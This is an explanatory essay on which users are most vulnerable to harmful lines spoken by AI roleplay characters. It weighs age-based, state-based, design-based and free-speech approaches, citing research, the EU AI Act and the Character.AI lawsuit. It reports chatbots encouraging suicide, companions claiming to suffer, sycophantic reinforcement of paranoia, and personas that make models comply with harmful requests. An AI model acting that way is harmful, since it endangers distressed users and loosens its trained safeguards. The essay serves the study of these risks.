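# Which users are most vulnerable to harmful statements made inside AI roleplay

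## What AI roleplay is and how words spoken in it can harm

AI roleplay is a conversation in which an AI system speaks as a character and the user plays along. The character may be a pirate captain, a figure from a television series, a dead relative or an invented boyfriend. Some people roleplay for an evening. Others continue with the same character for months, and the chatbot becomes a companion AI, which is one that a company built or a user adopted for an ongoing personal relationship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the non-profit Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

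Characters in AI roleplay sometimes say things that could hurt the person playing. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) opens with three cases. A Belgian man took his own life after a chatbot called Eliza encouraged him to. A teenager died by suicide after talking with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. Another man set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II with his AI companion's encouragement. People still dispute whether the chatbots caused these acts, and some commentators see a moral panic. Millions of people use such platforms, and three cases are too few to show which of them are in danger. Who is most likely to be hurt depends on how a character's words come about and how they do harm.

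### How a persona works

A persona is the character that the AI plays, including its traits, history and way of speaking. Its writer starts by describing it in ordinary prose. Epic Games' *Create a Persona in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* gives the example of a fortune-teller in her forties who grew up in the desert, greets clients in riddles and blames the stars when a client's future looks unclear. SillyTavern, a program for chatting with characters, has separate boxes for a description, an opening message, a scenario and background lore. Anyone can write a character on Character.AI and make it public, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Character.AI*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator. So a stranger with no connection to the company may have decided how cruel or affectionate a character should be.

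The application typically puts the persona in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user often never sees. The model itself does not retain the story between replies. Each time the user writes a line, the application sends the model the persona, as much of the earlier conversation as fits, and often some stored notes about the user or the plot, which companies advertise as "memory". The model then writes a line that fits what this character would say to this person at this point. If the character is a bully, that line may well be cruel.

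Training is the reason an assistant would not normally write that line. A language model first learns to predict all kinds of text, including the speech of murderers and saints. Developers then train it further to play one part, the helpful and harmless assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that part inside three openly downloadable models. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles and recorded the activity inside the network. The roles differed most along a single line, with evaluators and consultants near the assistant's end and ghosts and bards near the other. They then asked a model to take on a role, put an unrelated question to it, and followed with a harmful request. The further the first answer lay from the assistant's end, the more often the model complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The choice of character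 also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel about equally far from the assistant's end. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only loosely tethers a model to its assistant role, though none of their three models was at the frontier even at the time.

Other findings complicate this. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reviews work in which personas increased toxic text and extra training for roleplay weakened safety under some personas and scenarios. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) examines the opposite problem, in which language models fail to play villains. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with a persona at first answered more unsafe requests than models without one, and also refused more harmless requests. As the conversation went on, their responses to unsafe requests became more like those of the models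 without a persona.

Much of this evidence comes from counting dangerous answers to dangerous questions. This is an imperfect measure of the risk to a player, who may ask for nothing dangerous and still receive a harmful line because it suits the scene.

### What a character can say that hurts

Knox and colleagues count something as harm when it leaves a person worse off overall than they would have been without the AI companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. By that definition, making the player cry is not enough to make a story harmful, since many people want stories that do this. The statements that raise concern fall roughly into five overlapping kinds. The sample lines here are invented.

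- Abuse aimed at the user's character. A ship's captain tells the user's deckhand, "You're a coward, and nobody aboard trusts you."
- Approval of self-harm or violence. A knight says of the user's rival, "He laughed at you. Make him pay in blood." A ghost who welcomes the news that the user's character wants to die belongs here too.
- Sexual or coercive pressure. A jealous lover says, "If you loved me, you wouldn't keep saying no." Knox and colleagues cite reporting that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" interactions with children.
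- False advice. A village healer says, "Throw out those tablets. My herbs will do more for you." The user may have real tablets in the house.
- Claims to be real or to suffer. "I'm no program. When you close the app I lie here in the dark, and it hurts." Users of the companion app Replika have described guilt at deleting or neglecting their companions, and some companions have answered by describing themselves as hurt or afraid.

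The wording of a line is a poor guide to whether it will do harm. The jealous lover's line contains no word that a simple filter would catch, and *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* notes that surface measures of toxicity can miss social threats in neutral-looking language. A filter might well catch the captain's line, although a player who chose a pirate story may enjoy it.

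### The pretend frame

The pretend frame, the shared understanding that the words belong to the story and nobody sincerely means them, ought to protect the player. The philosopher Kendall Walton gave the most influential account of how this works in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). He argues that people engage with a novel or a film much as children play a game. A prop, such as the text of a novel or a cup used as a stethoscope, makes certain things true in the game, and the players imagine accordingly. Voinea and colleagues give the example of Prince Myshkin in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, who never existed but has epilepsy in the story. A reader who denied that he has epilepsy would have misunderstood the novel, but readers can imagine it without believing it. The novel is not a lie either, because fiction involves no intention to deceive, as Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taking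 the unreal seriously*.

Voinea and colleagues extend Walton's account to chatbots with one change. A chatbot's text responds to the user, unlike Dostoevsky's, so the user and the chatbot build the story together. The researchers describe a woman named Ayrin who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and specified his temperament. In later conversations, the model added that Leo had two other lovers.

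Unlike a reader of *The Idiot*, the user in a roleplay is also part of the story. In *Videogames as Self-Involving Interactive Fictions*, Robson and Meskin (2016) argue that players of video games and tabletop role-playing games make things fictionally true of themselves, which is why they say "I defeated the dragon". The same reasoning applies to what other characters say to the user. When the AI's captain calls the user's deckhand a coward, he has, within the story, called the user a coward.

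Quarantine means keeping what is true only in a story separate from what one believes about the world. In *On the relation between pretense and belief*, the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler pairs it with mirroring, in which pretend events follow roughly the logic of real ones. Because of mirroring, a child who tips over a cup at a pretend tea party understands that the cup is now empty, but because of quarantine, the child does not expect the table to be wet. Roleplay relies on both, since mirroring lets an insult in the story work as an insult, and quarantine should keep it there. But quarantine can fail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) gives the example of someone who imagines a monster in a closet and then hesitates to open the door.

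The fictional frame is probably harder to maintain in AI roleplay than in a game among friends. In a tabletop game, the other players help maintain it, along with a game master who acts as storyteller and referee. In a chat, the user maintains it mostly alone, with some help from notices such as Character.AI's warning that everything characters say is made up. A character's claim to be real is especially hard to interpret because it also fits the story. Dostoevsky's Prince Myshkin would say he was real if anyone asked him. The user can't tell from the words alone whether such a claim is part of the story or a statement about the software.

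It is also unclear how far people treat chatbots as fiction. Voinea and colleagues rely on users' own accounts, such as Ayrin's remark that she does not believe Leo is real but that his effects on her life are. A handful of quotations cannot show how common that attitude is. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that knowing they are talking to a computer may not stop people from responding as if to a mind, since in ordinary life fluent language comes from people. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) grants that the comparison with interactive fiction offers insight, but denies that it resolves the ethical concerns.

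### Three routes from words to harm

A character's words can do harm most obviously when the user takes them as sincere. The user may think that a person is typing, believe the character's claim to be conscious, or accept the healer's advice as medical fact. Gander and colleagues note that people confuse fiction with fact either as they take it in or when they later recall it. Someone who knew the healer was invented may remember, a month later, only having heard somewhere that the tablets do little good.

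Carry-over is a belief, feeling or action that passes from the story into life even though the person knows it was a story. People who study role-playing games call a version of it "bleed". *Pretensive Shared Reality* (Kapitany, Hampejs and Goldstein, 2022) describes players who feel sincere grief when a character dies and still recognise where the grief came from. Bleed can also pass from life into the story, as when a player's fear of spiders shapes what the character does. A user who privately thinks he is a coward may have written that into his deckhand, and the captain's insult then applies to the user as well as the character.

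Voinea and colleagues cite a much older case, reports that suicides rose among young men after Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774. These reports are weak evidence that the novel caused the deaths, but a reader could identify with Werther without believing he was real. Psychologists have tested how far knowing that something is pretend protects people's beliefs and feelings.

Attachment to a chatbot can also make its words more hurtful. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) draws on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, and describes people who formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. An insult is easy to shrug off when it comes from a character the user has just met, but from a companion who has greeted the user every morning for a year, it can feel like a judgement by someone who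 matters, whatever the user believes about machines.

Knox and colleagues reprint a post by a Replika user who knew the companion was a program but worried about what would happen to her if their conversations ever had to stop. The user had not been able to face talking to her since the thought occurred. Krueger and Roberts (2024) argue in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* that users, as part of the make-believe, give the artificial agent a life of its own, including things it does when nobody is looking. This would partly explain the user's worry.

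These routes to harm can combine in one person, but they need different remedies. A label stating that the character is fictional may correct someone who took its words as sincere, but the grieving player and the attached user already know the character is fictional.

### Exposure, susceptibility and severity

Vulnerability to harmful statements has three parts. Exposure is how often a user encounters them. Susceptibility is how strongly a given statement affects that user compared with others. Severity is how bad the consequences are when a statement does harm, and it depends heavily on the user's circumstances. A statement that makes one person lose a night's sleep could be far more dangerous to someone already close to suicide.

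Looking only at exposure, the easiest factor to count, can mislead. Suppose a person's expected harm is the product of exposure, susceptibility (the chance that a harmful line does damage) and severity (the number of bad days that follow). Someone with low exposure can then face more expected harm than someone with high exposure if the other two factors are large enough.

| | Keen players of horror stories | Occasional users in a personal crisis |
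|---|---|---|
| Harmful lines met per month | 40 | 5 |
| Chance that a line does damage | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Bad days when it does | 2 | 10 |
| Expected bad days per person per month | 0.08 | 1 |

The horror players meet eight times as many harmful lines as the users in crisis, but the expected harm to each user in crisis is more than twelve times as great. If there are a hundred horror players for every user in crisis, the players have eight bad days a month between them, compared with one for the user in crisis. A company that wanted to reduce total harm would therefore start with the horror players, while one that wanted to protect the person worst off would start with the users in crisis.

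The sum also holds exposure fixed, but Lu and colleagues found signs that it varies with the user's state. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas, using language models instructed to play certain kinds of users. In conversations about code or improving a piece of writing, the models being tested stayed near their assistant role. In therapy-like conversations they drifted away from it, and disclosures of emotional vulnerability were among the messages that set off the drift. In a separate case study, one model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts in a simulated user in distress. Lu and colleagues say a study with human users is needed. If the pattern holds there, the people whom harmful lines would hurt most may also prompt the model to produce more of them, which would make the 5 in the table too low.

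Product designers and regulators act on guesses about these quantities when they choose age gates, adaptive safeguards and evaluation populations. An age gate is a rule or technical check that bars or limits users below a certain age. An adaptive safeguard adjusts its protection to signs of risk in the user or the conversation. An evaluation population is the set of real or simulated people on whom developers test a system's safety. A developer who fills it with calm adult players will learn very little about the right-hand column.

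## The case for protecting users by age or diagnosis, and the case for going by their present state

A company cannot measure how susceptible each user is before a character speaks, so it needs other signs to decide whom to protect. The group view is that protection should depend on age, disability or diagnosis. The state view is that it should depend on a person's present condition and circumstances, such as how distressed or isolated they are this week. Both views would treat some users differently from others, but they differ on which signs identify susceptible users.

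### The case for going by group

Common Sense Media favors protecting users by age. In April 2025 it published tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other products, conducted with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab, and recommended that nobody under 18 use social AI companions. "Until there are stronger safeguards, kids should not be using them. Period," the lab's founder, Nina Vasan, said in Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025). Her wording suggests that the recommendation could change if safeguards improve.

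In *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, Vasan told Sanford (2025) that the prefrontal cortex, which helps people make decisions, control impulses and regulate emotion, is still developing in adolescence, and that teenagers are more inclined to act on impulse and form intense attachments. She says "they know the companions are fantasy", but the companions still feel like friends. So her case rests on carry-over and attachment more than on teenagers mistaking the story for fact, and a notice that the characters are made up would not address her concern.

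The risks also change with age. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI suggests that younger children may struggle to tell fantasy from reality, tweens may form one-sided attachments to characters, and teenagers may use companions to avoid the harder work of real relationships. A single limit at 18 covers all of these risks without anyone having to work out which ones apply to a particular child. Darja Djordjevic, a psychiatrist in the same lab, argued in The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots* (2025) that chatbots "can't have a sense for where a young person is developmentally". An older cousin playing the same game would probably notice if a scene became too much for a twelve-year-old.

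The reviewers argue that blocking only the harmful characters wouldn't work because "you can't separate the good from the bad". A character who helps with a poem, they say, will also take up romance or violence if the conversation goes there. Character.AI had extra protections for teenagers, but for some testers these seemed to disappear when they switched from typing to voice.

Age limits also have practical advantages. A person's birth date doesn't change with their mood, and the law already sets age limits for alcohol and driving, so parents and courts know how they work. A company can apply them without reading users' messages, though it has to find out how old users are. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objects that age verification "threatens the free speech and privacy of all users". Djordjevic supports age verification, and told The Markup that society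 has to weigh risks against benefits as medicine does, including the benefit of preventing child suicide.

Common Sense Media extends the argument from age to diagnosis, warning that companions might intensify depression, anxiety disorders, ADHD, bipolar disorder and vulnerability to psychosis. According to Vasan, people with these conditions may already struggle with rumination or compulsive behaviour, and a companion that is always available and follows their lead can worsen both. Even so, Common Sense Media's recommended ban is based on age alone, so it would not apply to adults with depression.

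The tests show convincingly that researchers posing as teenagers could get sexual roleplay and encouragement of self-harm out of the products, which is evidence about teenagers' exposure to such material. But the testers drew much of the same sexual material from accounts modelled on adults, and they had no real teenagers whose reactions they could compare with those of adults. The claim that teenagers are more susceptible therefore rests on the developmental argument, which the tests neither strengthen nor weaken.

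### What European law prohibits

The European Union has put a version of the group view into law, and its version includes disability. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act prohibits selling or using an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". This is narrower than it sounds. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, the Commission sets out four conditions that must all hold:

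1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially, which means impairing their ability to make an informed decision so that they do something they would not otherwise have done.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

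A plausible causal link must connect them. The company need not have meant any harm, since the effect is enough.

A pirate captain who calls a fifteen-year-old's deckhand a coward would almost certainly not meet these conditions, even if the fifteen-year-old cried. A companion that exploited a child's fear of losing it, keeping her up night after night until she became ill, would come much closer. The Commission gives the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. It also describes a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour, but lists it under the neighbouring ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), which protects everyone.

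Article 5(1)(b) sets no minimum age and does not ban companions or roleplay. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission accepts that companions may fall under both bans if they exploit vulnerabilities harmfully, but it prefers to monitor them for now and leave the list of prohibitions unchanged. According to the report, the enforcement rules apply from 2 August 2026, so authorities have had little time to test the wording. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to add bans concerning systems that generate non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

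The argument about groups depends most on the words "due to", which the European Commission reads to mean that the susceptibility must result from belonging to one of the listed groups. It puts other vulnerable groups outside the article. A man whose wife died last month belongs to none of the listed groups, however badly a character's words might hurt him. Galli and Novelli argue that vulnerability is part of every interaction between people and AI, in degrees that depend on the design, and that the phrase "specific social situation" could be read to include it. That reading would extend the article well beyond the groups it names.

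### What parents and experts would accept

Some parents and specialists who have read young people's AI roleplay chats also want some limits to be more flexible than a fixed cutoff at 18. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 Americans, some of them parents and the rest with a background in developmental psychology, and showed them excerpts from real Character.AI chats donated by users aged 13 to 21. Twelve participants would accept romantic roleplay for minors under certain conditions, while six rejected it for anyone under 18. There was strong agreement that sexually explicit content was wrong for all minors, but several participants wanted the other limits to depend on maturity, because readiness varies so much between young people of the same age. They also thought that trauma, bullying or mental health problems could make a young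 person easier to hurt.

A single mention of self-harm was often enough for the parents to rate a conversation as high risk, but the experts wanted to know whether the subject kept coming back and whether the young person was spending more and more time on it.

Their proposals were more varied than a ban:

- Film-style ratings for characters, so that a child too young for a horror film could not chat with its murderer.
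- Cards that disclose a character's age, values and likely behaviour.
- Settings that each family could adjust, with concrete examples of what every level allows.
- A neutral "lobby" character who would check on the user after an intense scene.
- Soft stops within the story. One participant suggested that Percy Jackson, the hero of a series of children's novels, might remember his honour and leave the room, where a flat refusal would only annoy the user.

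The parents and experts disagreed about when parents should be alerted. Many parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying or disturbing characters. The experts would mostly reserve alerts for crises such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm, since teenagers who feel watched may stop confiding in anyone. Yu and colleagues learned what these adults would tolerate, but not who gets hurt. The sample was small and self-selected, no teenagers took part in the interviews, and a relevant degree was enough to count as an expert.

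### The case for going by present state

One argument for going by users' present state is that age and diagnosis can misjudge who is at risk. A seventeen-year-old who writes a comic space opera with a chatbot and then goes out with friends may be in very little danger. The danger may be considerable for a thirty-five-year-old with no diagnosis who has lost his job, sleeps badly and talks to one character until three in the morning. Loneliness and distress occur at every age, with and without a diagnosis, and they come and go.

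Two cases in Sanford's article fit the argument for going by a user's present state, and Vasan raised the first. Al Nowatzki, a podcast host, was 46 and had no existing mental health condition when his companion on Nomi suggested suicide to him. The replies disturbed him and he reported them. An age gate or a check for diagnoses would not have kept those replies from him, and he might have taken them very differently in a worse month. Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, had first used ChatGPT for homework and later as a confidant, according to his parents' lawsuit. If the lawsuit is right, the important change was in how he used it. A ban on companions for under-18s would not obviously have covered ChatGPT, because it is a general assistant.

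The most developed account of why present state should matter comes from Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*. Psychiatrists use the phrase *folie à deux* for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. The researchers, who include clinicians, propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot, and they call the process bidirectional belief amplification. It runs roughly like this:

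1. During training, people score a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers that score well. People tend to like answers that support what they already think, so the model learns to agree with its users, a tendency known as sycophancy.
2. A user arrives with a worry, for example that her colleagues left her out of lunch on purpose. She gives more weight to signs that fit the worry than to signs that don't, which psychologists call confirmation bias.
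3. The chatbot goes along with her. Its reply is fluent and confident, so it sounds like a second opinion from someone well informed, although much of it is her own suspicion in other words.
4. She is now surer, and her next message is more suspicious. That message joins the text from which the model produces its next reply, and the reply moves further in the same direction.
5. Meanwhile she comes to feel that the chatbot understands her better than other people do. She talks less to friends, who might have told her that the team simply forgot, and more to the chatbot.

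AI roleplay could make the third step even easier, because a character written as suspicious, or as blindly devoted to the user, has a reason within the story to agree with her.

To test whether the loop was possible, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, play a user with some degree of paranoia while another copy played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each conversation started with the missed lunch and ran for ten turns, and a third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, after accounting for how paranoid each side already was, a more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid one from the user (a coefficient of 0.37), and the effect in the other direction was somewhat stronger (0.45). This is better evidence about chatbots than about people,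 because a language model playing a worried person may pick up its partner's tone much more readily than a worried person would.

If the loop works in people, a user's circumstances would matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose her worry starts at 4 out of 10 and each exchange with the chatbot raises it by a fifth. After four exchanges it is 8.3. Now suppose she also sees a friend after every second exchange, and each visit lowers her worry by two points. After four exchanges and two visits it is 3.4, although her age, her diagnosis and the chatbot are the same.

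Most of the questions that Dohnány and colleagues want clinicians to ask are about things that can change, such as whether the patient talks to friends and family less because of the chatbot, or whether it has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned. They also want developers to build adaptive safeguards.

They still expect people with mental health conditions to be at greater risk, partly because people with psychosis are prone to forming confident beliefs on little evidence. They suggest more tentatively that people with autistic traits might be more inclined to see chatbots as human-like. They call many aspects of their proposal speculative, since nobody knows how common the loop is.

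Protecting users by their present state is also difficult in practice, because the company has to work out that state from only what the user types. In its discussion of manipulation, the European Commission concedes that a provider may be unable to foresee that events in a person's private life will make them depressed. But a company that holds months of someone's late-night conversations knows more about that person than most providers would.

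### Differences between groups and within them

The two sides could accept everything so far and still disagree about how much groups differ from each other compared with how much people differ within each group. Suppose researchers could score everyone's susceptibility, and teenagers' and adults' scores followed bell curves of the same width. If the average teenager scored half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) higher than the average adult, a randomly chosen teenager would be more susceptible than a randomly chosen adult only about 64% of the time. In a population split evenly between the two groups, age would account for about 6% of the variation in susceptibility.

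A supporter of the group view can fairly reply that serious harm probably happens at the extremes, where a modest difference in averages can have a large effect. If the danger line is two standard deviations above the adult average, about 2.3% of adults and about 6.7% of teenagers fall beyond it, so the rate among teenagers is nearly three times as high.

The gate's usefulness also depends on how many teenagers and adults use the product. With 1,000 teenagers and 4,000 adults, 67 teenagers and 91 adults are beyond the line. An age gate at 18 keeps out those 67 teenagers along with 933 who are not beyond the line, and it does not protect the 91 adults. If the gap between the averages were one and a half standard deviations, 309 teenagers would be beyond the line, and the gate would cover most of the people in danger.

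This arithmetic is based on a fixed score for each person, but under the state view scores change. If people cross the threshold and return within a few weeks, a single check at sign-up will miss many of them, whatever it measures. But a crude sign that companies can read reliably may protect more people than a better one that they often misread. To measure these differences, researchers would have to compare how people of different ages and diagnoses react to the same harmful statement, and how the same people react in good weeks and bad ones.

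## The case for safer products for everyone, and the case for leaving fiction to its users

Two other positions do not involve sorting users by vulnerability. According to the design view, companies should make their products safe for everyone, so nobody has to work out which users are fragile. According to the fiction view, most users know they are playing, and restrictions harm them.

### Who is responsible for a story that nobody at the company wrote

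When a knight in an AI roleplay approves of murder, the model generates the line, often for a user who asked for a ruthless knight. Nobody at the AI company writes it, so the company might seem no more responsible for what users do than Goethe was for what readers did after finishing *Werther*. Voinea and colleagues test that idea by comparing chatbots with novels and video games on four dimensions.

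| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators' control | Complete before publication, almost none afterwards | Developers set the rules and can patch them, though players find ways round | The company sets the starting personality and the limits, and can change both at any time |
| Fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed, partly open to the player's choices | Grows with every message and can take in the user's real life |
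| Kind of engagement | The reader interprets | The player acts within the rules | The user helps to write the story |
| Structure of the experience | Chapters and an ending | Usually levels or missions, though some online worlds never close | Available at any hour, with no natural end |

At first the comparison seems to help the companies, since a chatbot's maker decides much less of the story than a novelist does. Voinea and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

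1. People who make something have a duty to take reasonable steps against harms that a prudent person could foresee and that they are able to reduce.
2. AI companies can foresee kinds of harm. They can monitor conversations as they happen, and some risks are obvious in advance, such as users becoming attached to a character that remembers them.
3. They can also act on what they learn. When Replika's chatbots sexually harassed users, the company changed the chatbots. Goethe could only have published a revised edition or advised people how to read the old one.
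4. Companies design chatbots in ways that blur the line between the story and ordinary life. The app looks like a messaging app, and the character flatters the user and says it missed them. Nothing in the chat does the work of a chapter heading or a loading screen. The researchers call the result "leaky" fiction.
5. So a company is morally responsible for foreseeable harms that it did not take reasonable steps to reduce, even if it could not have predicted any particular reply.

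Voinea and colleagues think a company may have to withdraw a companion that keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to fix it. Their conclusion is about moral responsibility, not legal liability.

The second premise is probably the weakest, because a company can monitor text but can't see what the text does to people. Voinea and colleagues concede that monitoring tools struggle with sarcasm, idiom and context, all of which are common in roleplay. A user whose knight begs for death may be enjoying a tragedy or may mean it. The company also rarely learns what happens after the conversation. A user who stops writing may have made friends, lost interest or died. Monitoring can therefore measure exposure to harmful lines much better than harm itself. Without monitoring, the company knows only that some users will react badly, which a publisher of horror novels also knows.

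A narrower version of the argument holds despite this objection. If a user steps out of the story and says plainly that she wants to die, the character should not encourage her. A company can foresee that situation and test for it before release without knowing anything about the user's life.

The fourth premise has a different problem. Even if companies blur the line between fiction and reality on purpose, it remains to be shown that this causes the harm. Voinea and colleagues infer from the companies' commercial incentives that the leakiness is "presumably not accidental". Megan Garcia (2025), who sued Character.AI's maker after her 14-year-old son's suicide, told the US Senate that the company had designed its chatbots to hook children. But Voinea and colleagues also argue that people can be deeply moved by fiction they know is fiction. If so, a clearer line might not have helped the people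 who were hurt.

They reply that most users will keep the story separate from real life, but that children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment styles may find this harder. They also recommend limits on use for minors and vulnerable users, so even in defending the design view they distinguish between groups of users.

Unlike age gates or checks on a user's state, safer design can protect people without first identifying them as vulnerable. Al Nowatzki, the 46-year-old whose Nomi companion suggested suicide, would have needed no label or monitoring if Nomi had built a companion that did not do this. But design changes also restrict people who were in no danger. Voinea and colleagues suggest limiting memory and first-person speech because both encourage attachment. Those limits would also weaken the fiction, since a pirate captain is less convincing if he can't say "I" or remember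 last week's mutiny.

### Layers of vulnerability

Some ethicists object to calling whole groups vulnerable. Rules for medical research have long listed populations that need extra protection, such as children and prisoners. In *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009), the Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna argued that such labels make vulnerability look like a fixed property of everyone in the group. She proposed thinking in layers instead. In her example, being a woman does not by itself make someone vulnerable, but living in a country that restricts reproductive rights adds a layer, and being poor in that country adds another. An educated woman with money may avoid many of the consequences. Layers can overlap, and removing one need not remove the others. In later work, Luna gave priority to layers that tend to cause others.

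The idea of layered vulnerability fits AI roleplay well. A fifteen-year-old boy may have just changed schools, sleep badly, and have an AI companion that acts hurt whenever he logs off. The company behind the companion created the last layer and could quickly remove it.

Voinea and colleagues describe a similar interaction between a product and its surroundings. A company may adjust its chatbot to suit a country where many people are hostile to sexual minorities. The chatbot then adds to the pressure a gay teenager there already faces at home and at school. He would be less vulnerable to what a chatbot says if he used a different one or lived in a different town.

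Luna's account only partly supports the design view. Bereavement and insomnia are also layers of vulnerability, which a supporter of the state view would want to look for. Legislators would struggle to write a law about layers, whereas a law based on age is easy to understand. A group label is also still fairly accurate when nearly everyone in the group shares the same layer, as may be true of very young children.

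### The case for leaving fiction to its users

Many users say they know what they are doing. One woman quoted by Voinea and colleagues compared her chatbot partner to romance novels, which people read "even though you know it's not true". Someone who had used a chatbot to imitate a dead person said, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him". Rosanna Ramos, who turned to a chatbot partner while she was in an abusive relationship, knew the partner was an AI and sometimes pretended otherwise. On the fiction view, it would be condescending to tell these people they are confused, and unkind to take the character away.

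Many users also choose dark characters on purpose. Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, searched Character.AI for "boyfriend" and found "Murderer Boyfriend" among the most popular results. Adults can read novels about murderers without permission, and it is not obvious why they should need permission to talk to a fictional one. Bhat also reviews research on fan fiction, costume play and online roleplay, in which people try out identities they may not be able to explore safely elsewhere.

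Abrupt restrictions can take this away from people who were not in danger. Replika reduced erotic roleplay for users who had wanted it as well as for users its chatbots had harassed, and some of them mourned the companions they had known.

Users' statements are weaker evidence than they look, though. Bhat surveyed 344 Character.AI users anonymously and found boundary confusion and addictive engagement among the recurring themes. This shows that some users have these experiences but not how many, and the same is true of the quotations on the other side. Users who know that a character isn't real may also still be harmed through carry-over or attachment.

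Civil liberties groups make a different argument, which doesn't depend on roleplay being harmless to users. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), filed in Garcia's lawsuit, treats users as speakers. A distraught *Star Trek* fan who asks a chatbot to comfort him as Commander Spock is expressing something through that character. He is also a listener, and the brief cites US Supreme Court cases that protect the right to receive speech. In a 1965 case about foreign propaganda, Justice Brennan thought Americans had a right to receive it whether or not the foreign government had a right to send it.

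Another example in the brief supports both sides. A *New York Times* journalist's prompts led Microsoft's chatbot to play a machine with forbidden desires, and he was astonished when it confessed to them. The brief offers this as a case of someone shaping a story without noticing. But if an adult journalist can fail to notice that he is in a story, users are less reliably aware that they are pretending than the fiction view requires.

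The two groups worry about what governments would do if chatbot output had no protection. A legislature might, for example, forbid chatbots from writing wedding vows for same-sex couples. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) likewise argues that treating AI output as speech is better than letting the government decide what AI may say.

In *Free Speech Tradeoffs and Roleplaying Chatbots*, the legal scholar Clay Calvert (2025) discusses a Texas lawsuit in which two minors and their mothers asked a court to take Character.AI offline until the company had fixed its defects. He asks whether it is right to sacrifice the speech rights of more than 20 million monthly users to protect a vulnerable few. But he praises Character.AI for giving teenagers a separate, more cautious model, which does not restrict adults' access, and criticises the company for doing so only after a death.

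"A few" can still be a lot of people on a platform of that size. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm in a year (an invented figure), that would be 2,000 people. Shutting down the platform is also the most extreme remedy, and an argument against it is a weak argument against milder measures, such as stopping characters from claiming to be licensed therapists.

### The First Amendment defence in court

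In January 2025, Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, used several of these arguments when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025) explains the motion. The company mainly argued that her claims targeted expressive content, which the First Amendment protects, and that courts had regularly dismissed similar claims against media companies, including claims over suicides. It added that a victory for Garcia would violate users' right to receive speech. Calvert considers this argument critical because a court could accept it without deciding whether the speaker is the chatbot or its creators. The company also argued that product liability law didn't apply because Character.AI is a service that conveys ideas, not a product.

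Garcia replied that listeners' rights derive from a human speaker's rights and that a chatbot is more like a parrot, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. In her *Order* (2025), she accepted that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor argue on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company still had to show that a chatbot's output is speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that it is.

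Character.AI had compared its characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway answered that the company had to explain how the two are alike, since the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made any expressive choice when a company leaves a decision about content to a language model. Conway thought Character.AI's output seemed closer to that case than to video games.

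She also ruled that the app counts as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concern defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages, giving characters human mannerisms and offering no way to exclude indecent content. She found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. Voinea and colleagues also base moral responsibility on foreseeability and control.

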